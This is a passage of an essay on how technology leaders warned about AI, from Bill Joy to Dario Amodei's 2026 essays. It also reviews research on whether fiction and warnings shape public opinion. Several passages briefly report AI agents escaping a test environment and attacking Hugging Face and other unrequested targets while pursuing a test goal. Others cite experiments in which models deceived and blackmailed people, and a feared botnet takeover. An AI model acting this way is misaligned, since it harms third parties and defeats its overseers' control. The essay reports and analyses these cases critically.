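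The obvious objection to applying Huxley's warning to chatbots is that people choose to use them, while the citizens of *Brave New World* are bred and conditioned to want what they are given. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, some users were so upset at losing what they saw as a friend that the company restored it for paying customers within days. A reader of Huxley might see people who had traded freedom for comfort asking for the comfort back. But these users complained publicly to the company that supplied it, and the company gave way. The people ruled by Mustapha Mond, a World Controller in the novel, could never have forced such a change.

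Because people choose to use AI, their situation isn't comparable to the World State, where the government formed people's tastes before they were born. But Huxley also thought that putting the pills on sale would be enough, because he assumed that people would take them willingly. Whether their willingness is enough to dismiss his warning depends on what they know and how easily they can stop. Most users don't know what a company trained its chatbot to maximise. One person can usually stop using a companion app easily, though some would find it painful. Stopping is much harder for a hospital if its doctors have become worse at working without the software, or for a firm whose competitors all use it.

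## How have technology leaders warned about AI, and what did they take from fiction?

Since 2000, many of the best-known warnings have come from people who, unlike Butler, Forster and Huxley, build computers and AI systems or run companies that sell them. They know more about the technology than a novelist could, and they also have more to gain or lose from what the public believes about it. The early warnings relied mainly on images and forecasts, while several from 2026 point to things AI systems have already done.

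### Bill Joy's essay

Bill Joy was chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems when *Wired*, a magazine that normally celebrated new technology, published his essay *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species. He traced his unease to meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. Until then he had thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but Kurzweil, whom he respected, thought they might come soon.

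Joy feared these technologies because their products might copy themselves, and because a few people could misuse them without a large factory or rare materials. He took some of his examples from fiction, including the Borg, the half-mechanical swarm in *Star Trek*, and Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist loses his family to a senseless attack and releases a disease in revenge. Joy said we were lucky that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a mathematician rather than a molecular biologist. Joy called for "relinquishment", or giving up research that was too dangerous, which is much the same advice that Victor Frankenstein gives but doesn't follow.

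John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid replied that Joy was looking at technology in isolation. They argued that governments, courts, markets and protest movements also shape what becomes of an invention, and gave the example of genetically modified food, which had seemed unstoppable until the public objected. This is a good answer to the view that technology follows a fixed path, but a weaker one to the scenario in *The White Plague*, because a boycott wouldn't stop a single aggrieved man with a laboratory.

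Sawyer, a science-fiction writer, was among those who sided with Joy on AI. *Bill Joy, 15 years on* (Sawyer, 2015) looks back at the newspaper reply he published in March 2000. A reader commented that Sawyer had agreed with Joy about the dangers of AI and cited the agency that polices AI in William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, but later wrote the *WWW* novels, in which the web becomes conscious and is kind. Sawyer's example, like Butler's, shows that the plot of a novel need not be what its author predicts.

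### A film and a demon

Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote a newspaper article prompted by the release of the 2014 film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist whose mind ends up in a computer. They argued that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, and perhaps our worst ever. They summarised I. J. Good's argument about machines that improve their own design, and noted that Vinge called the result a singularity. They took little from the film beyond the word Depp's character uses for it, "transcendence".

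Their own comparison was with a superior alien civilisation that sends a text message to say it will arrive in a few decades. We would hardly reply that we'd leave the lights on, they wrote, but people were responding to AI in more or less that way. The comparison explains why it makes sense to start early, but it takes for granted that the aliens are coming and roughly when, and sceptics doubted both of these things about such machines. They complained that hardly anyone was doing serious research on the problem, but didn't ask for any restriction on AI.

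That August, Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and said that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with AI "we are summoning the demon". He compared this to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon. He also suggested some regulatory oversight. The following month the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years.

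Musk's comparison of AI to a summoned demon is right about overconfidence but misleading about malice. The man with the pentagram fails because he trusts his containment too much, and AI agents have since broken out of a test environment that their makers trusted. But a demon is evil before anyone summons it, while Bostrom's argument doesn't require malice. Brooks's reply therefore addressed Musk's demon image and not the argument in Bostrom's book.

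Later writers have sometimes linked Musk's warnings to fiction he may not have had in mind. In Dubai in 2017, he said that a scientist can become too engrossed in his work to realise its ramifications, and Big Think suggests that he was thinking of *Frankenstein*. The remark fits Victor Frankenstein, but it also fits Joy's worry about his own colleagues.

### Open letters from 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, published a letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter asked whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", which restates Butler's prediction as a question. Musk signed the letter. A group of AI ethics researchers that included Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender answered that talk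 of imaginary future minds drew attention away from harm that companies were already doing. No laboratory stopped, and within six months the letter had become known as "the great AI 'pause' that wasn't", according to Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?*.

The statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war followed in May. It was a single sentence with no story, evidence or request for any particular action, so people who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign it, and its influence came from the signers' reputations.

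South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* describes a June 2024 letter in which current and former staff asked for protection from retaliation and complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns outside their companies. Their complaint about secrecy did not rely on fiction, though readers of *Frankenstein* will recognise it.

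In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed neither this call nor the earlier pause letter, though all three had signed the one-sentence statement of 2023, which required no action from them.

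### The employees' letter of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,171 signatures at one count, all from employees of leading AI firms, and the number kept growing. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it.

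The letter argues as follows:

1. The leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research.
2. Progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems.
3. Society may therefore need a way to buy time.
4. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together.
5. The US government should support an international effort to develop those tools.

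The letter doesn't invoke demons or films, but it offers no measurements either. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, but the letter doesn't mention this. Its argument starts with what companies believe, and it acknowledges that the effect on progress is hard to predict. Some signers added evidence in their comments. Dawn Song of Meta cited CyberGym and ExploitGym, two tests in which AI agents find and exploit flaws in real software. Others used older language. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Good had introduced the term "intelligence explosion" sixty-one years earlier.

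The signers didn't agree on much beyond the text. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said he didn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred planning to panicking. Signing the letter is evidence that someone wants a way to slow AI development to exist, but not that they want it used now.

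The companies' replies were friendly and vague. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI hoped to contribute to work led by the US government and that Anthropic was glad to see broad agreement, while Meta declined to comment. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that it might be necessary to pace AI development to give society time to "harden". He called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

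### Amodei's three essays

Amodei published three long essays on the subject in 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, set out five kinds of danger. *Policy on the AI Exponential* followed in June, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September.

| Month | How the essay opens | Main evidence of danger | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | A scene from the film *Contact* | Experiments in which AI models deceived and blackmailed people | Transparency laws and limits on selling chips to China |
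| June | Treebeard, from *The Lord of the Rings* | The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model | Compulsory testing, with government power to block a release |
| September | The benefits of AI, and his father's death from a disease that soon became curable | AI systems helping to build their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face | A slower pace, with outside evaluators inside every leading company |

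In January, Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. In September he wrote that the industry must slow down. Both times, he wanted democracies to gain a lead by denying China chips, then use some of that lead to proceed more cautiously. In January he expected this to allow only "a slight moderation", but by September he hoped it would allow an extra year or two.

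He gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

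Amodei's warning is much better than Musk's because it describes how the harm would happen, gives an example, and includes a date, so readers will be able to see by September 2027 whether it came true. But it relies heavily on the example, in which the agents behaved as Amodei fears but lacked the ability he fears. How soon other agents will have that ability is his own estimate.

Amodei also says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could hardly act in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He is probably right about the research. But the pause letter also called for using the time to build regulators and systems of oversight, which didn't require better models. In his own June essay, he complains that lawmaking is at least a year behind AI.

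Some of his evidence comes from inside Anthropic. The January essay says that by mid-2025 the company's measurements suggested that AI models might be doubling or tripling a person's chance of success in several areas relevant to making biological weapons. Outsiders have trouble checking such a figure because it comes from the company's tests of its own product. The evaluators he proposed in September would have the same kind of access as employees, which would help, provided they could publish their findings.

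### What Amodei took from fiction

Amodei's January essay refers often to fiction. Its title comes from a scene in *Contact* in which a panel asks an astronomer what one question she would ask the aliens, and she chooses how they survived their "technological adolescence". The metaphor is more hopeful than it looks, because nearly all adolescents live to become adults, though Amodei does say that humanity could fail. The astronomer could only question aliens who had survived, so meeting some wouldn't tell her how many others had died out.

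Most of Amodei's other borrowings from fiction are decorative. The heading "I'm sorry, Dave" quotes the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but in that section Amodei argues against the view that AI systems will inevitably seek power. "Player piano" is the title of Kurt Vonnegut's novel about automation, but in the section with that name he argues from the history of farm work. "Black seas of infinity" is a phrase from a horror story by H. P. Lovecraft.

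In Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*, a boy destroys a real alien species while believing he is playing a simulation. Amodei cites the novel in a note on how an AI system might conclude that the world is a video game which it wins by defeating everyone else. Like Yudkowsky's story of the burning building, the novel shows only that this kind of mistake is conceivable. Amodei also thinks that stories of AI rebellion might influence the systems that learn from them, and so contribute to the danger they describe.

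Amodei draws most on Joy, whose *Wired* essay he read when it came out. He says it had "a profound impact" on him, although he thinks relinquishment goes too far. He quotes a long passage from it and uses it to argue that mass killing takes both motive and ability, which seldom occur in the same person. Someone able to make a plague usually has a good career and no wish to kill, but AI could give a "disturbed loner" the missing ability. One of Amodei's examples of a killer with rare skills is Kaczynski, whom Joy had discussed alongside the vengeful biologist of *The White Plague*. Amodei doesn't mention that novel, but his loner shares the biologist's purpose and, with AI, wouldn't need the same training.

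Amodei borrows freely from fiction, yet he complains that some of the least sensible voices in 2023 and 2024 used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that such labels lower the standing of anyone more worried than Amodei without answering their arguments. Amodei also complains that these people called for extreme measures without enough evidence. That is a fair criticism, but sounding like science fiction is not a fair test, and his own essay would fail it.

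The June essay compares the speeds of AI and Congress to those of the hobbits and Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. In Tolkien's book, however, Treebeard and the other tree-herders decide in about three days, faster than most legislatures, and then win their battle.

### Who agreed in September, and who didn't

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay within 48 hours, and that the US president called fear of AI a "hoax" soon after. The article doesn't list Mark Zuckerberg among the supporters, though his chief AI scientist had signed the July letter. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Altman says he agrees with Amodei and that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks.

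Technology leaders find it easier to agree that somebody should slow down than to agree on how. Rai reports in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* that Musk suggested companies test each other's models before release. Hassabis, who had already proposed an international standards body, told a summit in Dublin in October that the year's hacking incidents were early warning shots and that major ones could come as soon as 2027. Altman warned the UN Security Council about loss of human control and about a single company or country using AI to impose its will on others. In August, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had joined dozens of organisations in warning by letter that the world might have only months to prepare for AI-assisted hacking. They asked people to replace outdated technology and fix software flaws, which is probably the easiest advice in any of these documents to follow.

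Rai also describes a survey of 272 experts by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 12 per cent over five years, even if practical precautions are taken. The survey counted either more than a million deaths or losses above 100 billion dollars as a catastrophe, so Amodei's botnet would qualify on financial losses alone. The 12 per cent figure is alarming, but it is not an estimate of the risk of extinction.

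The best objection to the September plan, made by a columnist in The New Indian Express, is that it would have the United States slow down and widen its lead over China at the same time. He draws on a mathematical model of a race between two players. In one version, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. Export controls are meant to prevent this by slowing the laggard, but in the model the problem ends only when the laggard also comes to fear a catastrophe. The columnist says Amodei devotes one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing and three paragraphs to chips.

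He also doubts that anyone could check whether countries were keeping an agreement. Cold War arms treaties limited missiles, which satellites can count, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the building could tell the difference, but China would have to let them in. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, Amodei himself thinks a global agreement to pause is unlikely.

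### The stories that newspapers add

When technology leaders' warnings don't refer to fiction, journalists often add the references. In *Manifest Technology*, Dixon (2000) put Joy's argument under the heading "Star Trek or Terminator?" In 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* mentioned *The Terminator* and *Dune* alongside Amodei's essay. The agents that alarmed Amodei were trying to do well on a test and were not weapons.

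The Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny made a more thoughtful choice of story for its report on a warning from a researcher who had worked at two leading AI companies. The report begins with Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", in which satellites join the world's telephone networks into one system. The system becomes complex enough to be aware of itself, and markets, transport and military equipment begin to fail. These failures are close to what people now fear from an attack on connected computers, but in the story they happen because the network becomes conscious. Neither of Amodei's reasons for slowing down requires an AI system to be conscious, so a reader who starts from Clarke's story may mistakenly wait for signs of consciousness.

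### Yann LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has rejected most of these warnings for years. In a 2019 article, "Don't Fear the Terminator", he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals have a drive to dominate because it helped their ancestors survive, and that machines, which didn't evolve, won't have it unless somebody builds it in. Amodei describes a similar position in his January essay, that nobody worries about a robot vacuum cleaner murdering people because the impulse has nowhere to come from. He says in a note that he understands LeCun to hold this position.

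This is a strong argument against the robot revolts in films, where robots have human resentments without the history that gave us ours. The Hugging Face incident doesn't refute it, because OpenAI said that its models were extremely focused on finding a solution to the test, which is different from wanting to rule anyone. But the incident also shows that a system can do harm without wanting to dominate, as Omohundro had argued about his chess robot. Amodei gives another answer, that AI models learn from a vast amount of human writing and may pick up human motives from it. If so, they could acquire the desire to dominate without sharing our history.

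LeCun also says that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, and that a different design, with built-in goals and limits, would be easier to control. If he is right, fears of runaway self-improvement are premature. Amodei replies that people keep saying AI has stopped improving while its measured abilities keep rising. Even if progress does stall, companies already give agents built on language models access to real computers, and LeCun's criticism of that design gives little reason to trust it.

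### Are the warnings advertising?

In 2023 LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying through fear, and said that if they succeeded, a few companies would control AI. Others have repeated both claims. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) describes "existential risk" as Anthropic's marketing department and says the word "frontier" "functions like a moat". Quartz described the January essay as partly a "positioning statement". The New Indian Express columnist cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them. In September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

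O'Callahan, who signed the July letter, says in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. This is some evidence of sincerity, since he knows them and most critics don't, but it covers only the people he knows. He also suspects that the critics are partly afraid the warnings might be true, but this is a guess about his opponents' motives, and he objects when the critics make such guesses.

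Some of these warnings are hard to dismiss as advertising. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Hawking had no AI product to sell. Such warnings could still help an AI company later, because describing a product as dangerously powerful also promotes it as powerful.

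The charge that the warnings favour large firms is weaker for start-ups, because the transparency laws that Anthropic supported in California and New York don't apply to companies with less than 500 million dollars in annual revenue. Closer competitors have more reason to complain. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let companies work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but some forms of it would need an exemption from competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back. Willison (2026) points out that Anthropic didn't sign a July letter in support of open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei also wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Both positions have safety arguments in their favour, but they also serve Anthropic's interests.

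The September essay is convenient for Amodei in another way, because its main example is a competitor's failure, though he says that similar, less severe incidents happened at Anthropic and that every company should act as if the worst incident had been its own. The critics have interests too. LeCun worked for Meta while it was giving its models away, and has since founded a company to pursue the design he recommends.

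A warning is unlikely to be just a sales pitch if the company's private documents express as much concern as its public essays. Supporting a rule that costs the company more than its rivals would also be strong evidence of sincerity, as would keeping to a slower pace after falling behind. The known sacrifices so far are modest. Altman says the July breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and Anthropic says its filters against biological weapons add close to 5 per cent to the cost of running some models. The embedded evaluators may provide a harder test if one of them finds a serious fault just before an expensive release and the company has to choose between keeping the release date and acting on the finding.

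## Do stories and warnings change what the public thinks about AI?

Technology leaders publish their warnings partly to change people's minds, and critics of those warnings usually assume that they do. There is a fair amount of research on public attitudes to AI, but much of it can't detect influence. Researchers can use surveys to find out which films people have seen and how worried they are, but they need experiments to learn whether the films caused the worry, and they have run very few with films.

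### How many people have seen the films?

The figures on exposure date from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, cite a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 per cent of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. In July 2019, they ran their own survey, which asked 10,005 people in eight countries where they had learned about AI. Films or TV shows came third at 40 per cent, just behind social media (45 per cent) and television reports (42 per cent). Only 13 per cent had learned about AI from using products that contain it, a figure that is presumably much higher now that so many people use chatbots.

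These figures show that fiction reaches a lot of people, but they don't separate *The Terminator* from *Star Trek*, whose android officer is helpful and polite, or show what people concluded from either. One American in the survey complained that in films and books AI "ALWAYS ends badly", so at least some people treat fiction as evidence.

### British reactions to eight ideas about AI

A 2019 paper by Cave and colleagues describes an online survey of 1,078 people in the UK. Those who had heard of AI read eight statements based on the hopes and fears in Cave and Dihal's scheme. They reported which ideas they had come across in the media or in conversation, then rated each for how exciting or worrying it was and how likely it was to come true.

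| Idea | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Ease | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Dominance | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Immortality | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Gratification | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

In the table, concern seems to depend more on what the idea is than on how familiar it is. Ease was about as familiar as obsolescence but worried few people. Only a fifth of respondents had heard of alienation, the idea that people might come to prefer machines to each other, yet it worried more respondents than the familiar idea of an uprising did. The table compares ideas rather than people, so someone who has watched many robot films could still be more afraid of an uprising than someone who hasn't.

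The oddest reaction was to the gratification statement, that AI might become the perfect friend, always there to listen. Nearly three times as many people were concerned as excited. Cave and colleagues think respondents saw the drawback behind the cheerful wording. Respondents may have worked it out for themselves or remembered it from a film, but the survey doesn't show which.

People seldom brought up fiction unprompted. Of the 622 who described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots but only 14 mentioned fiction. Six of those named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, whose title is the term they were trying to explain, and two named *The Terminator*. People often forget where an idea came from, so this is weak evidence that fiction had little influence. But if films such as *I, Robot* were the main thing British people associated with AI, more of them should have mentioned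 fiction.

### The tone of the news

Newspapers might influence public opinion more than films do, since they claim to report facts. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) examined 30 years of AI coverage in *The New York Times*. Coverage rose sharply after 2009 and was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worries about loss of control, ethics and jobs grew in later years. This is evidence against the complaint that the press had always predicted disaster, at least for one serious American newspaper before 2016.

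The tone of news coverage has probably darkened since then. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of newspaper headlines which found that coverage increased and became more negative after the launch of ChatGPT.

A newspaper's tone is also a poor guide to what the public thinks. In the year Fast and Horvitz published their optimistic result, 36 per cent of people in a British Science Association survey said that AI threatened humanity's long-term survival, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). The comparison is loose, because the British public was reading different newspapers from the one Fast and Horvitz studied.

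Brauner and his co-authors also compared 1,110 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, using 71 short scenarios about what AI might do. The public saw more risk and less benefit than the experts did, and had a lower opinion of AI overall. The experts' own interests and experience could explain that gap as well as the media could. An earlier paper on the German public, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), found that perceived risk and benefit together accounted for nearly all the variation in how good or bad people thought a scenario was. How likely they thought it was made no significant difference. If this holds more widely, a warning that only persuades people that something is coming may not change whether they approve of it.

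### Why association is not effect

Several surveys have found that people who watch a lot of science fiction have different attitudes to new technology from people who don't. Such a difference can appear even if films have no effect on those attitudes.

Suppose that 100 people follow the news about AI and 100 don't. Of those who follow it, 80 watch a lot of science fiction, compared with 20 of those who don't. Suppose also that 60 per cent of those who follow the news are worried about AI and 20 per cent of the rest are, regardless of what they watch. Among the 100 people who watch a lot of science fiction, 52 are worried (48 who follow the news and 4 who don't). Among the 100 who don't watch a lot of it, 28 are. A survey with questions about films but not about news would show science-fiction viewers to be nearly twice as likely to worry, although all of the difference would come from the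 news.

Personality could do the same thing. Brauner and colleagues cite a study that linked fear of AI to neuroticism, the tendency to worry, among both Chinese and German participants. Anxious people may be drawn to frightening films, which would make the films seem to influence opinion more than they do. Or they may avoid such films, and a survey could then miss a real effect. Statisticians can adjust for the traits a survey measured, but no survey measures every trait that might matter.

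### Differences between countries

Nearly all the research comes from a few rich countries, mostly the United States, Britain and Germany. One exception is a survey by Kelley and colleagues, who asked people what feelings AI brought to mind. Around three in ten in Australia, Canada, the United States and France gave worried answers, compared with 14 per cent in South Korea and 9 per cent in India. The South Korean figure is more reliable than the Indian one because the samples came from online panels, which skew towards city dwellers in Brazil, India and Nigeria, and Indian panels are known in the industry for agreeable answers.

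South Koreans were the most likely of the eight nationalities to expect AI to weaken personal relationships (61 per cent), and 60 per cent said its long-term effect would be good or bad depending on what happens. But they were also the most likely to call it useful, which Kelley and colleagues connect with everyday experience. South Korea has more robots for its size than any other country, and respondents often mentioned AI assistants and automated homes. Friendlier fiction is another possible explanation, often given for Japan, but Japan was not in the survey, and a comparison of whole countries couldn't separate the effect of fiction from that of everyday experience.

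Evidence from China suggests that the direction of any media influence depends on how the media present AI. In one study that Brauner and colleagues (2024) summarise, media use there was associated with a more positive view of AI's benefits, possibly because government-controlled outlets present AI favourably. Another compared 27 Chinese and 30 American newspaper articles about AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and found that the Chinese articles more often described it as unthreatening. Both findings are associations, and the second is based on only 57 articles.

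### Killer robots

Campaigners for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Their opponents said the name was a scare tactic. In 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who later interviewed the campaigners for *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, tested whether the tactic worked.

Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans through the polling firm YouGov and reported the result on the blog Duck of Minerva. Half answered a question about a campaign to ban "autonomous weapons", and half answered a question about a campaign to stop "killer robots". The answers were almost the same, and most people in both groups supported a ban. With 500 people in each group, chance can produce a gap of about six percentage points, so the survey rules out a large effect of the label but not a small one.

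Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then looked at the films in a 2018 paper, which they summarised for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons, and half afterwards. The first half had therefore just been reminded of killer robots on screen, but overall they were no more opposed to the weapons than the second half. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed, and the reminder strengthened opposition only among the keenest fans.

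Only the order of the questions was random, so the link between people's past viewing of robot films and their opposition is an association. The reminder's effect on fans is an experimental result, but it rests on a small part of the sample, where flukes are common. The label test and the film test may not be independent, since both accounts describe 1,000 Americans and the same comparison of labels.

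Carpenter and Young concluded that people mainly dislike the weapons themselves. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* gives this conclusion some support. It reports that opposition in Carpenter's survey was most concentrated among the highly educated, the well-informed and the military, who presumably had more reliable sources of information than films such as *The Terminator*.

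Descriptions of what the weapons would do had more effect than the label. When the political scientist Michael Horowitz asked a plain question, 48 per cent of respondents opposed autonomous weapons and 38 per cent supported them. Opposition was lower among respondents he told to assume that the weapons would protect American troops and work better than the alternatives. Carpenter objected in another Duck of Minerva post that Horowitz had tried only favourable scenarios, and none in which the robots malfunctioned or killed civilians. The objection is a good reason not to treat his result as the public's settled view, but it assumes that unfavourable scenarios would have changed people's answers.

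### A full-length film

People often think of influence as someone watching a film and coming out with a different opinion. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues tested almost exactly this, though with only 56 students. They randomly assigned 29 to watch *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief befriends his care robot, and the other 27 to watch a film about a man who says he has built a time machine.

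The students who had seen the robot film felt they had a clearer idea of what a care robot could do, by a full point on a five-point scale, and the difference was nearly the same about two weeks later. But they were hardly more willing to use such a robot. The gap was 0.16 points right after the film and 0.12 points later, and chance could easily account for either. With so few students, the true immediate effect on willingness could be anything from a decrease of a third of a point to an increase of two-thirds of a point.

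Appel and colleagues think the film had an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of care robots tended to find them more compatible with their own values, and those students were more willing to use one. But only the film was assigned at random. The later steps are associations, and a student who already liked robots might have reported all three. The film was also friendly to robots. The researchers say a story about human hubris might have had a more negative effect, so we can learn little from their experiment about *Frankenstein* or *The Terminator*.

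### A packet of warnings

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) report an experiment they ran on Americans between January and May 2026. In the main part, 718 people read articles explaining chatbots or recommendation systems. Some versions described the systems in human terms, such as by saying that nobody understands "how they think", and others referred to their mechanisms. As with "killer robots", the wording made little or no difference to what people thought.

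Another 97 people read what the researchers call the Doomsday packet, excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. One excerpt said that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, these readers had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe. The researchers calculate that the data on society are about 147,000 times more probable if opinion changed than if it didn't, which is strong evidence of a change but doesn't measure its size. The result on loss of human control, the fear closest to the stories of revolt, was inconclusive, and views on AI replacing workers hardly changed.

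Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers with their own earlier ones, not with those of a group that had read something else. Participants may have guessed that the alarming articles were meant to influence their views. The questions about safety testing were also different the second time, which could explain some of the change in those answers. The result on society is more reliable because it rests on a single question about whether AI's impact is positive or negative.

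### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

The largest experiments address a complaint by critics of the 2023 pause letter that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. *Nature* agreed in an editorial that year, telling people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). Some of the specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suspected the same, but those interviews did not measure public opinion.

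*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, run between February and June 2024, that tested whether reading about AI changes what people think of it. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were in Britain and the rest were American. Most read five headlines with a few lines of text, either about existential risks, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

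Reading about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. This is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one step. On a ten-point version of the question, the rating rose by 0.31, but this could be due to chance after accounting for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested.

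If talk of extinction distracted people from present harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. In the first experiment, the rating of AI's capability to cause such harms rose slightly, by 0.18 points out of five. In the second, readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten. This was the only result that looks like distraction, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after the same allowance. The third and largest experiment found no sign of distraction. Even people who had just read about extinction thought present harms were the more likely problem.

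This is good evidence that talk of extinction doesn't distract individual readers from present harms. But people can easily worry about two things at once, while research budgets and parliamentary time are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked at policy and public debate and found the distraction claim largely unsupported there too, because attention to present harms had not fallen and had sometimes grown. That answer is reasonable but incomplete, because attention to present harms might have grown faster without the talk of extinction, and nobody can observe whether it would have.

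Some campaigners now think extinction is a poor message. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it has failed to mobilise the public and that people worry more when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people and say the results support this. They want to mobilise people, so somebody with less at stake should repeat the test. Their view does fit with what Hoes and Gilardi's participants found most pressing. Even people who worry may not act. In the British survey by Cave and colleagues, 62 per cent of respondents didn't feel able to influence how AI develops.

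### How large are the effects, and how long do they last?

The experiments suggest that one short text can make people somewhat more worried about the danger it describes, but that using a more frightening name for the same thing adds little. The best estimate of the text's effect, from Hoes and Gilardi, is about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. That is modest for one reader but could matter if millions of people read similar headlines.

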